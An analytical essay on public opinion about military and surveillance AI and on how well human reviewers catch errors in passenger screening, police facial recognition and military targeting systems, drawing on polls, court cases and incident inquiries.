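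*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, also found that military personnel don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, according to Lushenko's later paper. But some of the cadets' trust may be easy to change. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur" units, in which an AI gives the orders and people carry them out, about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. He adds that senior officers have learned to support systems they don't trust, because their superiors describe the technology as decisive.

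Soldiers' trust is a poor measure of whether a system is safe. If training can produce trust in an AI commander, soldiers could learn to trust a bad one. Distrust still has practical consequences, because soldiers who doubt a system may override it when it is right.

### The public on weapons

In a February 2026 survey of 1,976 American adults, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Support was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. The polling firm Morning Consult ran the survey for ITIF, a technology think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

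In March, Morning Consult asked another 2,200 adults about this in several ways for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). About 72% supported requiring an operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life, and 13% opposed it. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed" to choose for themselves when to kill someone in war. So at least 15% of the sample must have accepted autonomous killing without opposing a rule against it. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Others may have been thinking of rare cases, such as a ship under missile attack, because the question said "ever".

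The parties disagree, however, about using AI to choose targets. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether people supported "the military using AI to select military targets". Overall, 51% opposed it and 36% supported it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Among adults born since 1997, 69% opposed it.

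"Select" could mean suggesting a target to a commander or deciding to attack it, so a person who likes Maven but wants a human to approve each strike could honestly give either answer. Politicians who cite the 79% as support for limits on targeting software are therefore overstating what it shows.

A description of the benefits can move opinion the other way. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers in late March and early April. They leaned against AI when asked about its use in war. The pollsters then told them the military said AI had helped it identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace "that would not have been possible without AI". After that, more people supported this use than opposed it.

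Slingshot Strategies attributes the change to the move from an abstract question to a specific one, and notes that supporters distinguished AI that analyses data from AI that makes decisions. But the first question wasn't very abstract. It opened with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which primed people to think of the worst uses. The second question gave the military's account of its speed and left out civilian deaths, though several respondents brought up the bombing of a girls' school themselves. A fairer test would have described both the speed and the deaths, or put each question to a different random half of the sample.

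Lushenko cites two earlier studies that found similar effects. In a 2016 study by Horowitz, the public became more favourable to autonomous weapons when foreign competitors were developing them or when the weapons protected soldiers. In a 2023 study, the likelihood of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support more than any other factor. Part of the opposition is therefore a judgement about present technology, and could weaken as the weapons become more accurate.

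The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

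That last system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people accept military AI under certain conditions rather than rejecting it outright. They note that they described a defensive system, and that an offensive one would probably have met more opposition.

The survey is less informative about views on human approval of attacks than it first appears. It classifies one item as keeping a human in the loop, but respondents read only that AI systems "make suggestions for attack options" during combat. The item didn't specify who would approve the attack, how long that person would have to decide or what evidence they would see.

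The best predictor of support was the belief that AI is good for society in general. Respondents who scored one point higher on that belief rated the six uses 0.45 points higher on average. People who thought AI was risky were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. If so, a campaign against AI weapons could increase support for them by stressing how powerful AI has become.

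Jungherr and colleagues separately measured moral objection to machines that kill. It was almost unrelated to views of the six uses taken together, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. A public that strongly supports a ban on "killer robots" may therefore have little objection to software that proposes targets.

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon let pollsters ask about a real case of a company refusing certain uses of its AI. In the ITIF survey, 53% of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, for example by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

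Support for a compromise appears to depend on the other options a poll offers. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters in March what should happen when a company objects to certain military uses of its technology. 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% would let the military use the technology regardless. Americans for Responsible Innovation offered different choices: negotiate limits or safeguards, force the company to allow the uses, or ban it from doing business in the country. Negotiation was the most common answer, at 41%, but letting the company keep its own limits was not an option.

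Naming the two sides made the issue partisan. When Change Research described the dispute to voters, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Hegseth. Only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic, although two weeks earlier 43% of Republicans in the ITIF survey had said that companies should be able to restrict how their AI is used. The samples differ and the dispute had grown in the meantime, but many Republicans seem to have accepted the general idea and then backed their own party's defence secretary.

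In late February, 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the case, so many were probably reacting to a description they had just read.

The public also distinguishes between war and surveillance. According to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% of 1,251 likely voters thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. The share rose to 66% (52% among Republicans) when the purpose was to analyse citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against such surveillance, but the two questions were so similar that the difference between the answers is harder to attribute to its views.

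### The public on surveillance

Three polls taken within a month of each other gave very different pictures of how Americans feel about surveillance with AI.

| Poll | What people judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% | 44% |
| ITIF | Whether AI mass surveillance is necessary for safety or too dangerous | 30% | 54% |
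| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The government using AI to "continuously track and analyze" citizens' communications and movements | 24% | 62% |

Quinnipiac University's question includes a reason for the surveillance but doesn't specify who is being watched, so respondents could imagine foreign soldiers. The question at the bottom of the table specifies American citizens and includes no reason. Wording probably explains much of the gap, though the polls also differed in who would do the watching and whether people answered by telephone or online.

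Americans for Responsible Innovation sponsored a poll and overstated its results in the headline *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. Only 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, and 66% supported safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons when one question combined the two. The figures near three quarters were for support for human judgement over lethal force and for concern about surveillance, which isn't the same as support for a limit.

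Many people seem to want a legal process instead of a total ban. ITIF found that 46% would allow the government to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court's warrant. Section 702 lets agencies search intercepted messages for information about Americans without a warrant. In Demand Progress's poll, 12% of voters wanted Congress to renew that power unchanged, 37% wanted it to end, and 37% would renew it only with restrictions on buying personal data. The poll's reform option covered only data purchases, although Congress has mainly argued over warrants.

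These questions are about federal agencies and the armed forces, so they are weak evidence on whether people want police to scan faces in a shopping street. National averages can also hide the views of the people police watch most. If police closely watched a tenth of the population, all of whom objected, and 60% of everyone else approved, a poll would report 54% in favour. Quinnipiac University's tables for the two military questions break down the answers by party, sex, generation, income and education, but not by race, so they can't show whether such a divide exists.

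### What public support can justify

People who want a human to decide don't necessarily trust the human who would do it. In a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, only 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it, while 60% had little or none. An agency can't reassure that 60% by promising that its own employees will review every alert. Requiring a court warrant or banning certain searches would address their worry more directly. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, only 22% chose the most popular answer, an independent scientific or ethics board. The military and AI companies got 14% each.

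Popular support strengthens the case for restraint because limits on state power need public consent as well as good reasons. A legislature that requires human approval of lethal force can fairly claim to act for voters of both parties, but it has a weaker claim if it restricts targeting software, because the parties disagree about that.

The consent of civilians in a war zone also matters. In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke predicts that civilians would deeply distrust an invading force if they believed an AI was making its decisions, even if it obeyed every law of war. Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who explains that "A computer told me to be here." Both are plausible guesses, but the nine-country survey can't test them because it didn't cover the public in any active war zone.

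Public support for human review can't show that a reviewer will catch mistakes. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that researchers had proved an AI tool more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted both the AI and a human, while 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Using both may be sensible if they notice different things, though in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who had the final say did slightly worse than the AI alone.

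A patient who wants a doctor involved to catch errors could change their mind after seeing such results, but a patient who wants a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis might still want one. People support human approval of lethal force for the same two reasons. Pollsters could separate these reasons by asking whether people would still want human approval if it led to more civilian deaths.

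## What records of police and border systems show about human review

The EU's screening of air passengers provides the best published count of how often working reviewers reject a machine's suggestions. Special police units check airline bookings against watchlists and rules describing suspicious travel. A rule might flag a last-minute ticket, paid for in cash, on a route that drug couriers use. An officer must review every match before anyone acts on it.

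The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers after review. The table shows these shares, and the lower ones for 2018, as passengers per million.

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Reviewers passed on | 400 | 1,100 |
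| Reviewers discarded | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags discarded | 84% | 81% |

Reviewers discarded about four in five flags in both years, even though the software flagged more than twice as many people per million in 2019. They clearly weren't just approving whatever the software flagged.

The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied the 2019 shares to 924 million air passengers a year. The software would flag 5.45 million people, reviewers would clear 4.44 million of them, and 1.02 million names would go to the police and other authorities. The real totals were probably lower, because airlines may not have sent data for some of those flights. If reviewers had approved 95% of the flags, the authorities would have received about 4.2 million more names on the same assumptions.

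### Why most flags are wrong

Software that searches for rare people will mostly flag the wrong ones, even if it is fairly accurate. Let *p* be the share of passengers who are genuine targets, *s* the share of those targets that the software flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The fraction of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, wrong flags far outnumber correct ones. Nobody has published the number of targets, so the table shows results for three possible numbers, assuming that the software catches 90% of targets and flags 5,900 people per million in all.

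| Genuine targets per million | Targets flagged | Share of all flags | Share of the 1,100 names passed on, if reviewers keep every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 15% | 82% |

Even perfect reviewers would send the police a list of mostly innocent people, unless targets were fairly common. The bottom row is plausible, since watchlists include people wanted for much less than terrorism. If reviewers approved nearly everything, the proportions would be roughly those in the third column, and the police would have about 4,500 more people per million to investigate.

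The Commission's figures can't show whether reviewers discard the right flags. A reviewer who discarded four flags in five at random would produce the same figures, and the flags passed on would be no more likely to be correct than the original ones.

Booking records often lack a date of birth, and without one an officer may be unable to tell a wanted person from a traveller with the same common name. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them without more information would be too cumbersome or impossible. A discarded match can therefore mean either that the officer ruled the passenger out or that the officer couldn't tell. Discarding uncertain matches spares innocent travellers, but it can also let through a fugitive with a common name. Collecting dates of birth would prevent many false matches, but it would also mean collecting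 more data about everyone.

Reviewers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the authorities that receive the names often don't report what came of them. The Commission gives examples of success, such as a previously unknown passenger whose booking matched a rule for drug smugglers and who was carrying 4kg of heroin, but these don't show how many of the names passed on were useful. The Data Protection Board counts 13 such examples and points out that passport control would have caught at least one of the people anyway, a convicted drug offender arriving from outside the EU.

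### Arrests on a match alone

American police publish nothing comparable about facial recognition, so reporters assembled a record themselves. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that use it. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

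Fifteen of 23 is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that broke its rule once counts the same as one that did so every week. Some of the people arrested may also have been guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft while the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense" to identify suspects, but experiments suggest that people are not good at matching strangers' faces.

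The *Post* found that many officers made arrests despite their departments' written warnings that a match is only a lead. This is strong evidence against relying on such warnings.

### Porcha Woodruff

In February 2023, Detroit police investigating a robbery and carjacking ran video from a gas station through facial recognition. The search led them to Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

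Detroit's policy already required an analyst to verify any match and a supervisor to approve it. If police followed the policy, at least two people accepted the false match to Woodruff. Police then put a file photo of her in a lineup, and the carjacking victim chose it. The victim's choice wasn't independent confirmation of the match, because the software had selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the suspect.

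An officer prepared an arrest warrant based on the lineup. The officers who came to Woodruff's door had another chance to notice a problem, because she was visibly pregnant and the suspect was not, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They arrested her anyway, and she spent 11 hours in custody.

Woodruff sued. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", as Michigan Public (2025) reported, but dismissed her claim against the officer in August 2025. Levy ruled that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer didn't immediately know of anything that ruled her out. The city had already left the case by agreement, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

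Each check made the next mistake look more reasonable. Police used the match to justify the lineup and the lineup to justify the warrant, and together these helped protect the officer in court. So several human approvals can leave a wrongly accused person worse off than one would, if each approver treats the previous approval as evidence.

### Angela Lipps

More people had a chance to stop the arrest of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who says she had never been to Fargo, North Dakota.

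1. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo were investigating bank fraud. They ran the photo on a suspect's fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. It returned Lipps as somebody with similar features. West Fargo didn't have enough evidence to charge her and didn't do so, but it sent its report to the Fargo police, who were investigating similar frauds.
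2. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the report included surveillance images, according to International Business Times UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*.
3. A detective compared Lipps with the woman in Fargo's own footage and wrote that her face, build and hairstyle seemed to match. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* adds that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest.
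4. A prosecutor reviewed the case and a judge approved her extradition, according to a summary of the police's account by the news aggregator Particle News' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*.
5. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, as A&E (2026) recounts. She spent more than five months in custody.

Her defence lawyer then produced bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the case collapsed just before Christmas, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Detectives could have looked for such records in the spring.

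The detective in step 3 looked at the images and formed a judgement, as most rules on human oversight require. But the detective was checking the same thing as the software, whether two women looked alike. The bank records settled the matter because they did not depend on appearance.

Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that the Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards, then admitted mistakes a week later. CNN reported that their chief, Dave Zibolski, told reporters that senior officers hadn't known about West Fargo's software and "would not have allowed" its use. He has since prohibited it. Fargo's leaders thus believed they had a limit in place, but it had no effect on a lead that came from the neighboring department.

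### Who caught the mistakes, and how many there were

Lipps's lawyer found the decisive evidence, and in other cases that the *Post* describes, a lawyer or relative of the accused also challenged the identification. Police in St. Louis showed photographs to a security guard whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of his attackers. He first pointed to another man, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Christopher Gatlin, the software's match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. His public defender challenged the identification, and a judge threw it out after watching a recording of the session. In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had wrongly identified him.

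An arrest becomes known as wrongful only when the police's own checks have failed, so outsiders would be expected to have corrected these cases. But unlike most reviewers, the outsiders had a reason to assume that the match was wrong and to look for proof. This supports telling the accused early that police used facial recognition. Only seven American states had a law explicitly requiring that disclosure when the *Post* investigated.

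In January 2025 the *Post* knew of eight wrongful arrests. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a later count of fourteen. Part of the difference is timing, since Lipps's arrest came after the *Post*'s report. The two counts also use different definitions. The *Post* included Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail after the software correctly identified him in a video from a Miami bank. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. The ACLU counts arrests that followed a false match, which, read strictly, would not include his.

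Both counts are minimums, and we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody knows how many arrests followed a match. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found hundreds of arrests that followed a match in records from departments in just 15 states. Many of the people arrested never learned how police had found them.

### Detroit before and after

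Detroit first tried adding reviewers. After police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing from a watch shop, the department wrote a policy with three independent sign-offs, according to its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). That policy was in place when police arrested Woodruff. Williams's case had already gone through two human reviewers. A trained state examiner chose him from hundreds of candidates and later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". A shop employee who hadn't witnessed the theft then picked him from a set of photographs.

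The settlement of Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 went further by changing what police may do with a match. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the main rules:

- Police may not hold a lineup unless independent, reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime.
- A match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the request.
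- A lineup may not use the photograph that the software found, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.
- If prosecutors file charges, they must receive the forms describing the search.

As a check on the match, the examiner must record on those forms how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up as possible leads. If the database held six pictures of Williams and the software returned only one, its failure to return the other five would be a reason to doubt the match.

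Examiners must also reject unsuitable images and limit searches to violent crimes and serious home invasions, under the detailed rules attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce the settlement for four years.

Detroit police's facial recognition searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Searches seem to have slowed midway through 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) counted 69 by 25 June, which leaves only 31 for the rest of the year if both counts used the same method.

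| Period | Searches | Per week | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 | 2.6 | Earlier policy in force |
| January to 25 June 2023 | 69 | 2.7 | Police arrest Woodruff in February |
| Rest of 2023 | 31 | 1.1 | Police chief announces stricter rules in August |
| 2024 | 28 | 0.5 | Settlement in June |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.2 | First full year under the new rules |

Detroit police ran facial recognition searches as often in early 2023 as in 2021. The rate then fell by more than half before the settlement. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* confirms that the chief had announced new policies in August 2023, after the outcry over the Woodruff case. The department credits its rules for the fall. They probably explain much of it, but publicity and the threat of more lawsuits may also have made detectives cautious.

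Other explanations are weaker. *Board of Police Commissioners* (Ziyad, 2025), a set of notes from a public meeting, records the chief saying that violent crime was falling at a significant rate, but violent crime would have had to almost disappear to explain a 93% drop in searches since 2021. The department stopped paying for its own software in 2022, yet searches stayed frequent until mid-2023. Detroit police can still run searches through the Michigan State Police, and they told the local news site BridgeDetroit that their published figures include those searches. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the state police quoted $1,000 to provide it.

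The absence of new wrongful arrests is weak evidence that Detroit's rules made each search safer. The city has three known cases and made 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 alone, so there was fewer than one known wrongful arrest per hundred searches. At one per hundred, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would lead to fewer than one wrongful arrest even if each search was as risky as before. Searching less often still protects people, and the limits on what police could do with a match seem to have reduced searches when requiring extra signatures had not.

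The Detroit Police Department has no figures on how often a facial recognition search led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many robberies and murders went unsolved because detectives searched less. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. In early 2023, 30 of 69 did. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now send in only their most difficult images. The department has finished the audit of old cases that the settlement required but couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

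The 2023 report states that police had made no searches in violation of policy that year, though Woodruff had been arrested four months earlier. Officers can follow every rule for a search and still jail the wrong person because of what they do with the result, so compliance statistics don't rule out wrongful arrests.

### Britain's cameras

Live facial recognition in London has a much better record. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and recorded ten false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that none of the ten led to an arrest. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests over the same period to the cameras, and says more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. If each of those arrests followed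 a correct alert, at most about 1% of all alerts were false. At the worst rate in the government's laboratory tests, one false alert per 6,000 faces, there would have been at least 500 false alerts.

Most London alerts are right because the cameras rarely make mistakes and people on the watchlist are fairly common where police set up the cameras. The same arithmetic makes most passenger flags wrong. Two smaller operations show how much the share of correct alerts depends on how common people on the watchlist are.

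| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3,000,000 | 10 | Enough for 962 arrests |
| Sussex Police, winter 2025–26 | 180,000 | 0 | 61 |
| British Transport Police, pilot at London stations | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Sussex figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and those for the stations from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate at the stations was about three per million faces, almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's. At that rate Sussex would have expected about half a false alert, so having none was unremarkable, though Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate. Big Brother Watch called the station figures laughable,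 and the station cameras do seem to have failed, because they found nobody on the list. That is a good argument against scanning 330,000 travellers there, but it isn't evidence of faulty software.

Officers screened out false alerts less effectively than the low number of such alerts might suggest. They decided against approaching the person in only four of the 12 false alerts that the force counted in 2025. (The annual report's figure of ten covers the year to September.) The passenger units discarded four flags in five, though they have far more time than an officer in the street. No false alert led to an arrest, but most of the people wrongly flagged in London had to clear up the mistake by talking to officers, as Shaun Thompson did.

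Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant. Whether that is right depends largely on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If two in five were, it would do so about one time in 80. The make-up of the watchlist could also matter, since a passer-by can be mistaken only for somebody on it. Ten cases are too few to tell these causes apart, but they are enough to justify publishing the racial make-up of the people scanned and of the watchlist.

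The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* counts more than 2,100 arrests in all by the time the force won the court case over its policy in 2026. Some of those people would have been caught anyway, perhaps later or at greater cost. Police could find out how many by comparing arrests of wanted people in similar areas with and without cameras.

### What nobody counts

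When an examiner rejects a bad match, no one goes to jail and no newspaper reports it. Of Detroit's 69 searches in early 2023, 39 ended with no match. In some of those, a careful examiner may have prevented a wrongful arrest, and in others the software may have found no plausible candidate. The published report doesn't separate the two. A list of known wrongful arrests therefore makes human review look worse than it is. Police lists of successful arrests are also selective, and they make the technology look better than it is.

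Police forces could record what the software proposed, what the reviewer decided and what later evidence showed. They would then know how many errors reviewers catch, and which reviewers catch them.

Missed suspects are even harder to count. If a wanted person walks past a camera without setting off an alert, there is nothing for an officer to review. Police could estimate how often this happens by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past at known times. Border units could have a second team re-examine a random sample of discarded flags, without telling that team what the first one decided.

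Intelligence agencies publish the least. In many EU countries, passenger units can send them passengers' names, but the units often hear nothing back, partly because of confidentiality. Secrecy may justify withholding names and case details, but it is a weaker reason for withholding totals. The passenger units have shown that a security service can publish the share of flags its reviewers reject without identifying anyone.

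## What happened when militaries relied on automated targeting

Armed forces don't publish how often their reviewers reject a machine's suggestion, so the evidence from war comes mostly from disasters and the inquiries that followed them. The best-documented cases predate modern AI and involve satellites, radar and missile batteries. But like a Maven user today, the people in them had minutes at most to decide whether to trust what the system showed them.

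### Petrov and the satellites

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

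Petrov later said he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He therefore had specific evidence against the warning in time to use it, as few participants in the laboratory experiments did.

Petrov's story is a popular and fair argument for keeping people in the loop, but it proves less than people often suggest. Most of it comes from interviews he gave years later. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they had the same empty radar screens. Petrov said the odds of a real attack had seemed about even to him, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported it as real. If so, the safeguard depended on who was on shift and was not very reliable.

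### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew identify and attack them. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship's crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

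Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The Navy's inquiry broadly supports them. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted the code of an F-14 fighter. The inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted what they saw. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a survey for Newsweek, O'Connor (2026) also notes that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel.

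But Aegis was a little less helpful than this suggests, because it collected the right data but left people to interpret it. Its display gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether the number was rising, so a sailor had to compare successive readings in the middle of a gun battle. Some later analysts also think the system gave the airliner's original track number to another plane that really was descending, in which case the captain may have been asking about the wrong aircraft. The disaster is a poor argument for letting the ship fire by itself, but a better one for having the display mark climbing aircraft with an arrow.

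### Patriot batteries in Iraq

People made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. In March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile diving at its radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet. In April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

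A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

A Pentagon advisory panel later pointed out that there had been few real targets. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If a system mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile, that many sorties will produce about four false alarms. Alongside nine real missiles, this means nearly a third of the alarms will be for friendly aircraft. Europe's passenger-screening software has the same problem with rare targets, but its officers have time to look up a name. The panel recommended giving Patriot operators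 more control, since the Iraqi attacks had been light enough to allow it.

In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare Army and Navy air defence, where the two services do similar work with similar technology but have trained their crews differently. Army crews ran Patriot largely in automatic mode and learned to trust it. The Navy kept Aegis under closer human direction, and the captain decided beforehand how much the system could do by itself. The comparison suggests that an organisation's training and default settings affect overreliance as much as the software does.

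The comparison rests on a handful of incidents, though, and Patriot crews often have less time to decide than a ship's crew. The Vincennes was also a Navy ship under firm human control, and its crew killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot errors. Closer human control prevents some machine errors but also gives people more chances to make mistakes.

### Lavender

Air-defence crews decide whether to fire at something coming towards them. In Gaza, the Israeli military used software to search for people to attack.

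In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner site Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely each was to belong to a militant group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Before approving the bombing of a supposed junior member, an officer often spent about 20 seconds, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The military had checked a sample of the names and found about 90% of them correct.

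An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 of the people listed were not militants, and checking each target's sex would have spared only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. This denial is partly compatible with the officers' account, because officers can use a database that ranks people as a list of targets, and a rule requiring verification doesn't show how carefully analysts followed it. But the officers were anonymous, and nobody has published records that would show how long they spent checking each target.

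Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and emphasize the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. This is a weak rebuttal, because they make it in a footnote to a paper about something else. Still, the confidence threshold matters a great deal. Suppose 95% of the 10,000 highest-scoring names are correct and 75% of the next 10,000 are. A commander who asks for all 20,000 names instead of the first 10,000 raises the number of innocent people on the list from 500 to 3,000 without any change to the software.

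Commanders also set a limit on how many bystanders a strike could be expected to kill. The +972 officers said that early in the war the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Under such a rule, an officer could study a case for an hour, correctly confirm that the man is a fighter, and approve a strike that kills 15 of his neighbours. More time for review helps people whom the software has wrongly marked, but protecting the neighbours requires a lower limit on civilian deaths.

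### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of the Maven platform, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. According to O'Connor, the total was 13,000 after a month. After the first day, the forces averaged a little over 400 targets a day.

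People familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that Maven suggested and ranked the targets and supplied their coordinates. A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, still had to approve the targets. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war.

If one person should spend 20 minutes considering each target, a thousand targets require about 333 hours of staff time. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of 2,000 people from the Iraq war. The larger cell could do those 333 hours of work in ten minutes per person, while the team of 20 would need nearly 17 hours each. The exercises compared output, so they don't show that 20 people can look at each target as carefully as 2,000.

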